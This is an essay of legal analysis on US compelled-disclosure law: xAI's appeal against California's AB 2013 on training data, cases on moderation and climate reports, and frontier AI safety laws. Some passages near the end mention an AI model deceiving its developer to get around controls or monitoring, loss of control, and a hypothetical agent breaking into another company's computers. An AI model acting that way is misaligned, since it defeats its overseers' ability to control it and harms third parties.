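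He also left open whether California had asked for more than it needed. xAI has some good arguments on this point. The law covers every model released since 2022, including models that hardly anyone still uses. Some of the twelve topics are also harder to defend than others. A hospital could benefit from knowing that a developer trained its model on medical journals, but it is hard to see what the hospital would do with the date the developer first used them.

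This is why the judge could refuse the injunction and still see a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win. A one-in-three chance, for example, would be a distinct possibility but would not make a win likely. Sokhansanj and Arnold think the choice of test matters because it gives courts more room to ask whether a legislature demanded too much, even where some disclosure would be lawful.

### Can a disclosure law take a trade secret?

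The takings claim could succeed even if AB 2013 passed every free-speech test. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. xAI says its data sources, dataset sizes and data-cleaning methods all qualify. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need. The company argues that if rivals learned which sources they were missing, they would get them.

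The Supreme Court recognized trade secrets as property under the Takings Clause in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and whether disclosing the data could be a taking depended on the law when Monsanto submitted them. From 1972 to 1978, a federal statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such protection for data it submitted after Congress changed the rules, because it then knew what the agency could do with them.

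xAI says that it, too, relied on the law as it stood. It began developing models in the spring of 2023, and a legislator introduced AB 2013 only in January 2024. Sokhansanj agrees that the law's reach back to 2022 could strengthen the claim. But the argument works better for the early versions of Grok than for later ones. The governor signed the bill in September 2024, and xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, by which time it could have known that it would have to describe the data behind them.

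The company's other main precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then publish them. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, blocked the law as a taking without compensation. xAI quotes a passage that requires a state to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" if its law would destroy valuable trade secrets. The case is a good comparison for xAI because a list of data sources could help a rival copy a model, much as a list of ingredients could help it copy a cigarette.

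xAI presents the claim in two ways. The first is that AB 2013 takes its property outright. The owner of a trade secret has the right to keep others out, and publication ends that right for good. The Supreme Court treated the loss of a right to exclude as an automatic taking in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a case about union organizers' access to farms. If that reasoning applies, the state must pay, however useful the disclosure is.

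The second way uses a balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). Courts weigh the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic loss and the character of the government's action. On the last factor, xAI contrasts AB 2013 with Oregon's drug-price law, under which officials consider case by case whether the public needs to see a trade secret. AB 2013 gives developers no way to mark part of a summary as confidential.

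Judge Bernal decided the claim on the more basic ground that xAI had not identified its secrets. He accepted that facts about datasets could be trade secrets, but the Ninth Circuit requires a company to describe a secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in its field. xAI had written that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" and that the differences matter. According to PPC Land, it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

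xAI could fix this by giving the court specifics in confidence. As it points out itself, judges in other AI lawsuits have issued orders that protect training data from disclosure. Its own summary is a bigger problem, because the takings claim works only if the law requires a developer to reveal a secret, and xAI says that the summary it has already posted reveals none. The same goes for its rivals' summaries. Sokhansanj expects that if the attorney general accepts them, xAI will have to show why a similar document would cost it more than it cost OpenAI or Anthropic.

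### Is "high-level summary" too vague?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it requires, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI complained that it could not tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". For example, a developer could answer the question about copyrighted material with a yes or with a long inventory. xAI also pointed out that the statute requires documentation of data used to "train" a system but a summary of data used in its "development", which xAI reads as covering many more datasets.

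Judge Bernal was not persuaded. He conceded that "high-level summary" was not "the picture of clarity" by itself, but a precise list of topics follows it, and the Ninth Circuit does not require such lists to be complete. He also observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. He wanted more evidence about the legislature's intentions and the industry's vocabulary before deciding what "development" covers. xAI had also asked whether it must describe systems it licenses from others, but it had not claimed to license any.

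His answer about the word "dataset" is somewhat hasty. A company can use the word without difficulty and still not know whether a regulator will treat the public internet as one dataset or millions. The difference affects the summary's length, its cost and how much it reveals. The attorney general could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing guidance or approving an existing summary as an example.

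### The appeal

xAI filed its opening brief in May 2026, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It again asked for strict scrutiny. Its main argument is that commercial speech means speech that does no more than propose a transaction, and a training-data summary proposes nothing. It adds that it has no economic reason to publish one. It also argues that Judge Bernal should not have relied on the Oregon case, because drug companies there report to a state agency, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public themselves.

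California answered in July that the summaries contain facts that help people choose between models. "That is classic commercial speech," the state wrote, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It also argued that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had still not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

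The most detailed reply to xAI is Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the nonprofit filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil-society groups. The brief points out that xAI dropped the word "usually" from the Supreme Court's statement that commercial speech is "usually defined" as speech that only proposes a transaction. On motive, it notes that tobacco sellers have no economic reason to advertise health risks either. If lacking such a reason were enough to make speech noncommercial, hardly any required product warning would count as commercial.

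xAI also compared AB 2013 to the California law on social-media companies' moderation reports, which the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024. It singled out the duties to explain how datasets serve a system's "intended purpose" and why the developer cleaned them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that the moderation law made companies take positions on subjects such as hate speech, while nobody is arguing about why developers clean data. That seems right for routine cleaning, such as removing duplicates. It is less clearly right for a developer that filters out material it considers hateful or politically slanted, because explaining that choice comes closer to explaining a moderation policy.

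The two sides appear to have switched positions on which test applies. According to Judge Bernal's ruling, xAI argued that Zauderer review was the right standard for commercial speech, and PPC Land reports that California had argued for Central Hudson. xAI now says that Zauderer covers only misleading advertising. California now wants the most lenient review, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ninth Circuit precedent favors California on this point. In the Berkeley phone case, the court held that Zauderer can apply even when a disclosure does not correct a deception, so the Supreme Court's limited use of the test was a weak reason for Judge Bernal to set it aside.

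The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarizes its brief supporting California, adds that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers. That argument is attractive but a little risky for California, because the state's case for lenient review depends on the training-data summaries being product information, like an ingredient list, and they fit that description less well the more they matter to public debate.

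Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology lists many people who might use the summaries. Parents may want to know whether a chatbot's developer used datasets known to contain images of child sexual abuse. Users may care whether it used personal information. The business examples are more convincing, because a company in a regulated industry may face liability if the model it bought infringes copyright or exposes private health records. Such companies can hire people who understand datasets, so xAI's complaint that consumers lack expertise applies less to them.

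But many of these benefits require detail. A parent cannot learn much about a particular dataset from the words "public internet data". California and its supporters stress how general the summaries are when they discuss the burden on xAI and its trade secrets. The brief calls the law modest, notes that developers already publish similar information in model cards, and questions whether it could devastate a company recently valued at $250 billion. A very general summary would be easy to defend against the takings claim but might not help consumers enough to pass the Central Hudson test. Adding detail would help consumers more but also strengthen xAI's takings claim. According to Popular AI, the company argued in its September reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals.

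At the hearing on November 18, 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is hard because the list of topics is open-ended and a buyer might want to know almost anything. Nine days earlier, the court had suggested a limit in the climate-reporting case when it treated companies' own emissions differently from indirect ones. By analogy, a state could require facts about the product and how the company made it, but not about matters further removed from the sale. Under that limit, most of AB 2013's twelve topics would be allowed.

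The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in effect. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case, so the two sides are not yet gathering the evidence he found missing.

### What a ruling would mean for other disclosure laws

The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief. The company's speech and takings claims also challenge the law only as applied to xAI, so an injunction on those grounds might protect no other developer. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could matter far more, because federal trial judges in California and other western states would have to follow it.

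Transformer reports that if the court applied strict scrutiny, nearly any law requiring public disclosure could be at risk, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Its headline goes too far in saying "all AI transparency laws", because New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit and courts there could disagree unless the Supreme Court settled the matter. California might also copy Oregon's approach, in which companies report to an agency that publishes what is not a trade secret. xAI's own argument about the Oregon case distinguishes that arrangement from AB 2013, but the Ninth Circuit has also applied strict scrutiny to some reports that companies had to file with the state.

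A ruling under Central Hudson would leave disclosure laws in place but make them harder to defend. California would need evidence that people use the summaries and that a shorter list of topics would not be enough. Legislatures would have a reason to drop topics that are hard to justify and record why they kept the others. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer on the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology brief, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". The Ninth Circuit could also uphold the denial under Central Hudson without deciding whether Zauderer applies, as it did with Oregon's drug-price reports. The case would then return to Judge Bernal, and xAI would have the same "distinct possibility" of winning.

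A ruling under Zauderer would help states most. It would firmly support laws that require companies to disclose facts, such as what data a developer used or whether a user is talking to a machine. It would offer less support for SB 53's risk assessments, which a court could find neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

xAI could instead win on trade secrets or vagueness, which Transformer considers less threatening to other laws. SB 53, for example, already lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. California could add a similar exception to AB 2013, though developers might then use it to remove the details that make a summary useful. It could cure vagueness more cheaply by defining "dataset" and saying how long a summary should be.

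Supporters of the law expect xAI to lose. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that joined the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology brief, told Transformer that the company's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". His group has an interest in the outcome, but the earlier Ninth Circuit decisions on phones, drug prices and companies' own emissions support his prediction. If the Supreme Court reverses in the Oregon case, however, Judge Bernal's finding that a training-data summary is commercial speech would lose much of its basis.

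## When does a required report become a forced opinion?

xAI compared AB 2013 to California's law on content-moderation reports, citing a case won by X (formerly Twitter), another of Elon Musk's companies. In 2024, X persuaded the Ninth Circuit that the reports would force it to express opinions about hate speech. X later made much the same argument against a New York law and lost in August 2026. Courts agree that a state has more freedom to require facts about a company's own business than a judgment on a disputed question, but they disagree about which of the two a given report contains.

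### Content-moderation reports in California

California's AB 587 required social-media companies to report to the state's attorney general on how they moderated users' posts. According to the Second Circuit in *Volokh v. James* (2025), each company had to say whether its terms of service defined certain types of content, including hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, and disinformation or misinformation. It also had to describe in detail how it moderated each type, and give figures for the posts that users had flagged and that it had acted on.

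The trial judge, William Shubb of the Eastern District of California, refused to block the law. He conceded in his order that the reports did not easily fit the traditional definition of commercial speech, because they are not advertisements and companies have no particular economic reason to produce them. But two federal appeals courts had recently applied the lenient Zauderer review to "strikingly similar" requirements in Florida and Texas. According to Courthouse News, Shubb also found that the law did not make companies adopt the state's categories. On that view, a company with no rule against misinformation could report that it had none.

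The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It treated the reports as noncommercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail. The court reasoned that a company's moderation policies may be commercial speech, but its "opinions about and reasons for those policies" are different. It thought the reports would reveal such opinions, for instance whether a company counts posts about election fraud as misinformation. The court questioned California's argument that the law only provided transparency about a product, asking "Transparency into what?" (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy).

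The court also said that a less intrusive law would still inform consumers, such as one requiring a company to disclose whether it moderated certain categories of speech without having to define them in a public report. California never tested its case with fuller evidence because, according to Justia's *X Alleges New York's "Stop Hiding Hate" Act Impinges Free Speech*, it settled and accepted a permanent injunction against the reporting provisions.

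The court's distinction between a policy and the reasons for it makes sense, but much of what AB 587 required was not a reason. Anyone can read a document and check whether it defines hate speech. The figures are harder to classify, because someone has to sort posts into categories before counting them.

Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, thinks the court should have relied on the way such reports distort a company's editorial choices, and he finds its commercial speech argument harder to defend. A platform that must publish its removal figures under the heading "hate speech" may start removing more posts to improve the figures. That could happen even if every number were accurate, so Goldman's objection does not depend on calling the reports opinions.

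### Reports on risks to children

Less than three weeks before the X decision, the Ninth Circuit ruled on another California reporting requirement in NetChoice v. Bonta (2024). The state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required businesses to assess each online service that children were likely to use, including whether its design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content. Businesses then had to plan how to reduce any risks they found. They had to give the assessment to the attorney general on request, but the law kept it confidential.

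The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. A company's view of which content might harm children is not a purely factual statement, and by requiring companies to plan against that harm, the state enlisted them to censor speech on its behalf. California could instead have encouraged companies to offer content filters or taught parents to use them. Keeping the reports confidential did not change the result, because companies still had to form an opinion and write it down.

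This is a stronger case of a forced opinion than AB 587, because a company must make a judgment to say what might harm a child, whereas it could answer California's question about its terms of service by reading them. The court accepted that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might not raise this problem. It objected here because the risk was that children would see speech the state disfavored.

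### New York's two laws

New York passed its Hateful Conduct Law after a gunman killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in May 2022 and livestreamed the attack. It requires social-media networks to give users a way to report hateful conduct and to publish a policy on how they respond to reports. The law defines hateful conduct as using a network to "vilify, humiliate, or incite violence against" people on grounds such as race or religion. The First Amendment protects much speech that vilifies or humiliates people, including satire. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, sued with the video site Rumble and its subsidiary Locals, and a trial judge suspended the law in February 2023.

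On appeal, the Second Circuit saw two ways to read the policy requirement. If a network only had to publish whatever moderation policy it had, the law would require a fact about the network's service, much like a calorie count, and would pass Zauderer review. People might dispute the policies, the court wrote, but "the fact that they are what they are is not" controversial. If a network instead had to publish a policy on hateful conduct as New York defined it, it would have to build its rules around the state's idea of hateful conduct, and the requirement would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

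The court thought the second reading more natural. In August 2025, rather than choose, it sent three questions to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court:

1. Can a network comply if its policy does not address hateful conduct as the law defines it?
2. Can it comply if its reporting tool does not mention that definition either?
3. Must it tell each person who reports hateful conduct how it is handling the matter?

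On June 23, 2026, the state court answered yes, yes and no, by four votes to three. Mann and Polster's *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct Law* (2026) reports that a button for reporting "any complaint, whatever its nature" would satisfy the law, as would a published policy of removing nothing. The majority said the law compels "transparency by networks rather than endorsement", according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026). Judge Michael Garcia, dissenting in part, said the majority could not cut the definition out of the statute and warned that the resulting uncertainty made arbitrary enforcement more likely.

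The case then went back to the Second Circuit, which ordered further briefs. Mann and Polster expect the court to lift the injunction. They also doubt that many legislators intended a law that a company could satisfy by promising to ignore every complaint. The Second Circuit had observed that a general duty to publish moderation policies would do little to prevent another attack like the one in Buffalo.

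New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, signed in December 2024, is more demanding. It requires social-media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to disclose how they monitor hate speech, extremism, harassment, foreign political interference and disinformation. The companies must also give the attorney general information on the posts users flag and how the companies respond. Fines can reach $15,000 per violation per day. X sued in June 2025, calling the reporting provisions "a carbon copy" of the California ones it had defeated.

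Judge John Cronan, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, dismissed the suit on August 26, 2026. He applied Zauderer review, found the required information "purely factual and uncontroversial", and held that it was reasonably related to helping people make informed choices about social media. X had argued that the reports would expose its views on sensitive subjects. According to Reuters reporter Stempel's *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech law*, Cronan answered that every business uses judgment in deciding what to sell. He gave the example of Burger King, which chooses to offer higher-calorie food than the salad chain Sweetgreen, "but the disclosure of calorie information remains purely factual."

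The comparison answers part of X's argument. X's moderation policy may come from strong opinions about speech, but it is still a fact that X has that policy. The comparison works less well for counting posts, because a laboratory can measure the calories in a hamburger but no instrument can determine whether a post is hate speech. If X counts the posts it removed under its own rules, the total records what X did. But if X has to apply New York's idea of hate speech to get the total, it is closer to giving an opinion.

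X cannot amend its complaint, so the ruling is more final than a decision on a preliminary injunction. But it comes from one trial judge, and the Second Circuit could reverse it. In the Volokh case, the Second Circuit had compared the unconstitutional reading of New York's earlier law to California's reports, without suggesting that the Ninth Circuit was wrong. X could use that passage in an appeal, and New York could answer that the newer law names types of content without telling companies how to define them.

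Press-freedom groups object even to neutral disclosure requirements. In its brief in *Volokh v. James* (2023), the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argued that making publishers disclose their editorial standards makes some speech costlier or riskier to publish and stops news organizations from explaining their practices on their own terms. Few people would be comfortable with a state ordering newspapers to report how they decide which politicians to criticize, even if each newspaper could describe its own policy. The Second Circuit answered that users learn from a moderation policy what service they will get. That reasoning is more persuasive for a large platform that mainly hosts other people's posts than for a professor's blog.

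Judge Dennis Jacobs, who dissented in the Second Circuit, thought even a neutral rule would place a heavier burden on sites that host freer discussion, because they would attract more complaints. The majority called this plausible but untested. Users who disliked unmoderated discussion might read the policies and go elsewhere, which would reduce complaints.

### Emissions and climate risk

The Ninth Circuit returned to the problem in its November 2026 ruling on California's climate-reporting laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their own greenhouse-gas emissions (Scope 1) and those from the energy they buy (Scope 2). From 2027 they would also have had to report Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and others outside their control. The law covers about 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and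 SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report every two years on the financial risks that climate change poses to them.

The court left the Scope 1 and Scope 2 requirements in force. Climate change is politically controversial, but no company had to "assign moral significance to its emissions," in the majority's words as quoted by WilmerHale, or endorse the state's climate policy. The court also credited California's evidence, which included studies in which mandatory reporting cut these emissions by about 7% to 8%.

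All three judges found that the risk reports in SB 261 would probably fail strict scrutiny. The law required companies to make "value-laden" judgments on a "politically fraught" subject, as Stempel reports in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the court objected both to the predictions companies had to make and to assessments of how climate change should affect their strategy. Prediction alone can't be the problem, because US securities law already makes public companies tell investors about their material risks. The stronger objection is that California made companies discuss a contested subject within a framework the state had chosen.

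The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed for another reason. It asks only for figures, and the court did not treat them as disguised opinions. But the figures describe other people's conduct, so a company would have to collect data from its suppliers and customers or estimate it from industry averages. The court doubted that either method would be accurate enough to justify the requirement. California had also submitted no evidence that reporting Scope 3 emissions reduces them.

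Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked both laws entirely. The trial judge, Otis Wright, must still decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it cannot, California will probably also lose the Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports, the first of which were due the day after the ruling. The parties had until about November 23 to ask the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. The US Chamber of Commerce, which leads the challenge, has said it will seek permanent injunctions.

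### Facts that depend on judgments

The line between fact and opinion is useful but less clear than these decisions suggest. Most figures depend on a choice about what to count. Companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity using either the local grid average or their own supply contracts, and the totals can be very different. Restaurants told the Second Circuit that calorie rules were controversial because they made calories seem more important than other nutrients, but the court upheld the rules. If a debatable choice of measure were enough to turn a number into an opinion, hardly any required disclosure would be factual.

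A better test may be whether a company can answer truthfully without making a judgment it hasn't already made for its own purposes. A platform that bans hate speech has already had to define the term, so it can report its definition and removals without taking a new position. A platform with no such rule can say so, provided the state accepts that answer. The New York Court of Appeals saved the Hateful Conduct Law largely by accepting it.

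Under this test, the Ninth Circuit's decision on risks to children looks right, and so does most of its decision on climate-risk reports. Its decision on AB 587 is harder to defend if Judge Shubb read the law correctly. But the test may underrate the pressure that a list of categories creates. Suppose Texas made platforms report how many posts they had removed for expressing conservative views. A platform with no rule about conservative views could answer "none", but the question would still imply that such removals happen and are wrong. The platform might well change its moderation to avoid looking bad. People who approve of New York's list might not accept this requirement, even though both could pressure platforms in the same way.

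Legislatures can reduce the legal risk by letting companies describe their practices in their own terms, as frontier safety laws do when they require developers to publish their own safety plans. But this makes the reports harder to compare. If each platform defines hate speech for itself and one removes half as many posts as another, readers can't tell whether it hosted less hate speech, enforced its rules less or used a narrower definition.

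## Can a state make developers publish safety plans and test results?

California, New York and Illinois all have laws that require developers to publish safety plans and test results, and most of the duties in them would probably survive a free-speech challenge. The duty to summarize assessments of catastrophic risk is the most vulnerable, because it resembles the climate-risk reporting requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked in November 2026. No company appears to have challenged any of the three laws in court, so the arguments on both sides have to come from cases about other products.

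### What the three laws require

California acted first. Its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using "the same core regulatory template".

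Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers, and so do the fines. Because the threshold is based on computing power rather than the model's abilities, a company that finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing could fall below it. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

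A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include how the developer decides whether a capability is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the developer changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

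A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller companies have to include only basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Because developers can redact trade secrets, they would find it hard to bring the trade-secret claim that xAI has brought against AB 2013.

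Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, the agencies involved and what Illinois added.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Mostly January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
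| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Statement of who owns the company | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

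New York may diverge further because the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows the new office to write its own rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

A likely reason for the lack of lawsuits is that these laws require little that the major developers were not already doing. General reluctance to sue doesn't explain it, since xAI has sued California over training data and Colorado over discrimination by AI systems. California's legislators also softened SB 53 before passing it. They removed a planned audit requirement and raised the $100 million revenue threshold, according to a California Legislature analysis, and cut the $10 million maximum fine, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Some advocates of free markets also approve of the approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)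 calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. A company may also prefer to see how xAI's appeal over AB 2013 ends before challenging a requirement to publish its safety plan.

### Publishing a safety framework

A state would argue that a safety plan states facts about the developer's own business. The developer decides what counts as a dangerous capability and how to respond, and the law requires it to write those decisions down. New York's Hateful Conduct Law survived in the state's highest court on similar reasoning, because a network may publish whatever moderation policy it likes. Businesses that buy access to a model can also use the developer's safety plan, which helps the state argue that the plan is commercial speech.

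A challenger's best argument is that a developer can't cover the ten topics without accepting the state's premise that AI could cause a catastrophe. A company that thinks AI catastrophes are science fiction still has to explain how it sets thresholds for them and how it manages the risk that its own model will get around oversight. The Ninth Circuit blocked California's children's design code partly because it made businesses form opinions about a harm and plan against it. The challenger could add that California is again enlisting companies to suppress speech, because one of the listed catastrophes, expert help with a biological weapon, usually involves a model giving someone information.

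The children's code, however, was about speech that the state disfavored, while SB 53 is about deaths, injuries and property damage, and it excludes information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form. The skeptical company might also be able to comply honestly by saying that it has looked into the risk and considers it negligible, because California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each topic. The attorney general might not accept that answer, since the law defines a framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate these risks. The answer is less likely to satisfy New York's law, which requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

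All three laws also require developers to follow their frameworks and impose fines if they don't. This requirement regulates conduct, and courts tend to be lenient toward disclosures that support such rules. The argument is somewhat circular here because the company writes the rule itself, but it gives the state a second purpose for requiring publication, which is to let outsiders see what the company has bound itself to do.

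### Summarizing risk assessments

A summary of a risk assessment is likely to mix facts with judgments. A developer might report the fact that its model answered 12 of 100 test questions about nerve agents, and also conclude that the model poses no catastrophic risk. That conclusion is a prediction about an event that has never happened.

A challenger would compare such conclusions to the forecasts in the climate-risk reports. AI risk is less divisive than climate change, but experts disagree about it at least as much. If a court accepted the comparison, it would apply strict scrutiny.

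The state can reasonably reply that the climate law made companies discuss how changes in the world might affect them, while SB 53 makes developers discuss what their own products might do to other people. That is much closer to an ordinary product warning. The state also does not dictate the conclusion, and a developer summarizes only assessments it carried out under its own framework. The point about assessments is weaker than it looks, because the developer might never have carried them out if the law had not made it write a framework.

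Even under strict scrutiny, California would have a better case than most governments, because it can't publish the information itself. Usually only the developer can test a model before its release.

The challenger would answer that developers could send the summaries to the state in confidence. SB 53 already requires this for risks from internal use, so California would have difficulty arguing that it is unworkable. The state would then need evidence that publication does more, such as helping researchers find errors in the summaries or influencing which models customers choose. If California lost, SB 53's severability clause would let the rest of the law stand. The legislature could then require developers to publish only the test results and let readers draw their own conclusions.

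### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting is the easiest duty to defend. The developer sends the state a report with the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Governments have long required similar reports about plane crashes and drug side effects.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A challenger would focus on the deception provision, because two engineers could read the same record of a model's behavior and disagree about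 whether it was deceptive, let alone whether it raised the risk of a catastrophe. New York and Illinois reduce this difficulty a little by starting the reporting period once the developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

Defining reportable incidents narrowly makes the reporting duty easier to defend in court but less useful. A developer would probably not have to report that its AI agent broke into another company's computers unless someone was hurt, the damage was enormous or the agent had deceived the developer.

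### Reports that only the government sees

Incident reports and summaries of internal risks go only to regulators and are exempt from the states' public-records laws. Companies routinely make confidential filings, such as tax returns, and seldom object on free-speech grounds. One investment manager did object to disclosing its holdings to the SEC. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected the objection to filing with the agency and noted that the agency was the manager's only audience. Such a filing avoids much of the usual harm of compelled speech because the company does not have to deliver an unwanted message to its customers.

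The main precedent for a challenger is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors, which he was supposed to keep confidential. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3. It applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a disclosure rule to be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it. California collected the names from tens of thousands of charities but hardly ever used them to start an investigation. It had also mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms on its website.

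That decision protects people's freedom to support a cause without the government knowing, and a report about a stolen model does not threaten it. The ownership statements in New York and Illinois come a little closer to doing so, because a privately held developer has to name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did in the previous five years. But investors usually buy shares to make money, not to express a belief, so they would have trouble claiming the protection that donors get.

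The case is more useful as a warning about how a state should handle the information it collects. Only developers that have had an incident must report one, and the agencies must review every incident report a developer sends. But none of the three laws expressly requires anyone to review the regular summaries of internal risks. A state that collected these summaries without reading them would repeat California's mistake with the donor lists, and it would be holding information that could be very valuable to a hacker.

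Keeping disclosures confidential does not always protect a disclosure requirement from legal challenge, and it did not save the assessments in the children's code. A summary of internal risks sent only to the state contains the same kind of judgment as a published one, so confidentiality reduces the burden on the developer, but the summary is still opinion rather than fact.

### Undergoing an outside audit

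Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

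Opening records to an auditor is mostly conduct rather than speech, and public companies already have to do it with their accounts, so a free-speech challenge to the law's audit requirement would probably fail.

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and assess its internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions, on its own website, along with a summary of the findings. A developer writes its own safety framework, but this duty could make it publish an auditor's criticism of the company. A challenger would argue that the report is an opinion, and that Illinois could publish it instead, since the state receives a redacted copy anyway.

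Illinois would answer that investors have long relied on auditors' opinions in companies' annual reports, and that the audit only checks whether the developer has met its legal duties and followed its own plan. It could also say that nobody would mistake an auditor's signed report for the developer's own view. The argument that Illinois could publish the report itself is still fairly strong, but losing on that point would do the state little harm, because it could keep the audits and post the reports on a government website.

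### Not making false statements

All three laws forbid frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules restrict speech rather than compel it, so the question is when a state may punish a false statement.

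A state can easily punish false advertising, so a developer would have little defense if it told business customers that it tests every model for biological risks when it doesn't. The ban on lying about compliance with a safety framework is even safer from constitutional challenge, since someone can compare the framework with what the company did.

The ban on false statements about risk also covers statements outside advertising. It could apply to a chief executive who testifies to Congress or writes in a newspaper that fears of AI are overblown. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices agreed that a statement does not lose all protection just because it is false. A developer could argue that the state should not decide who is right about the dangers of AI and fine those who disagree.

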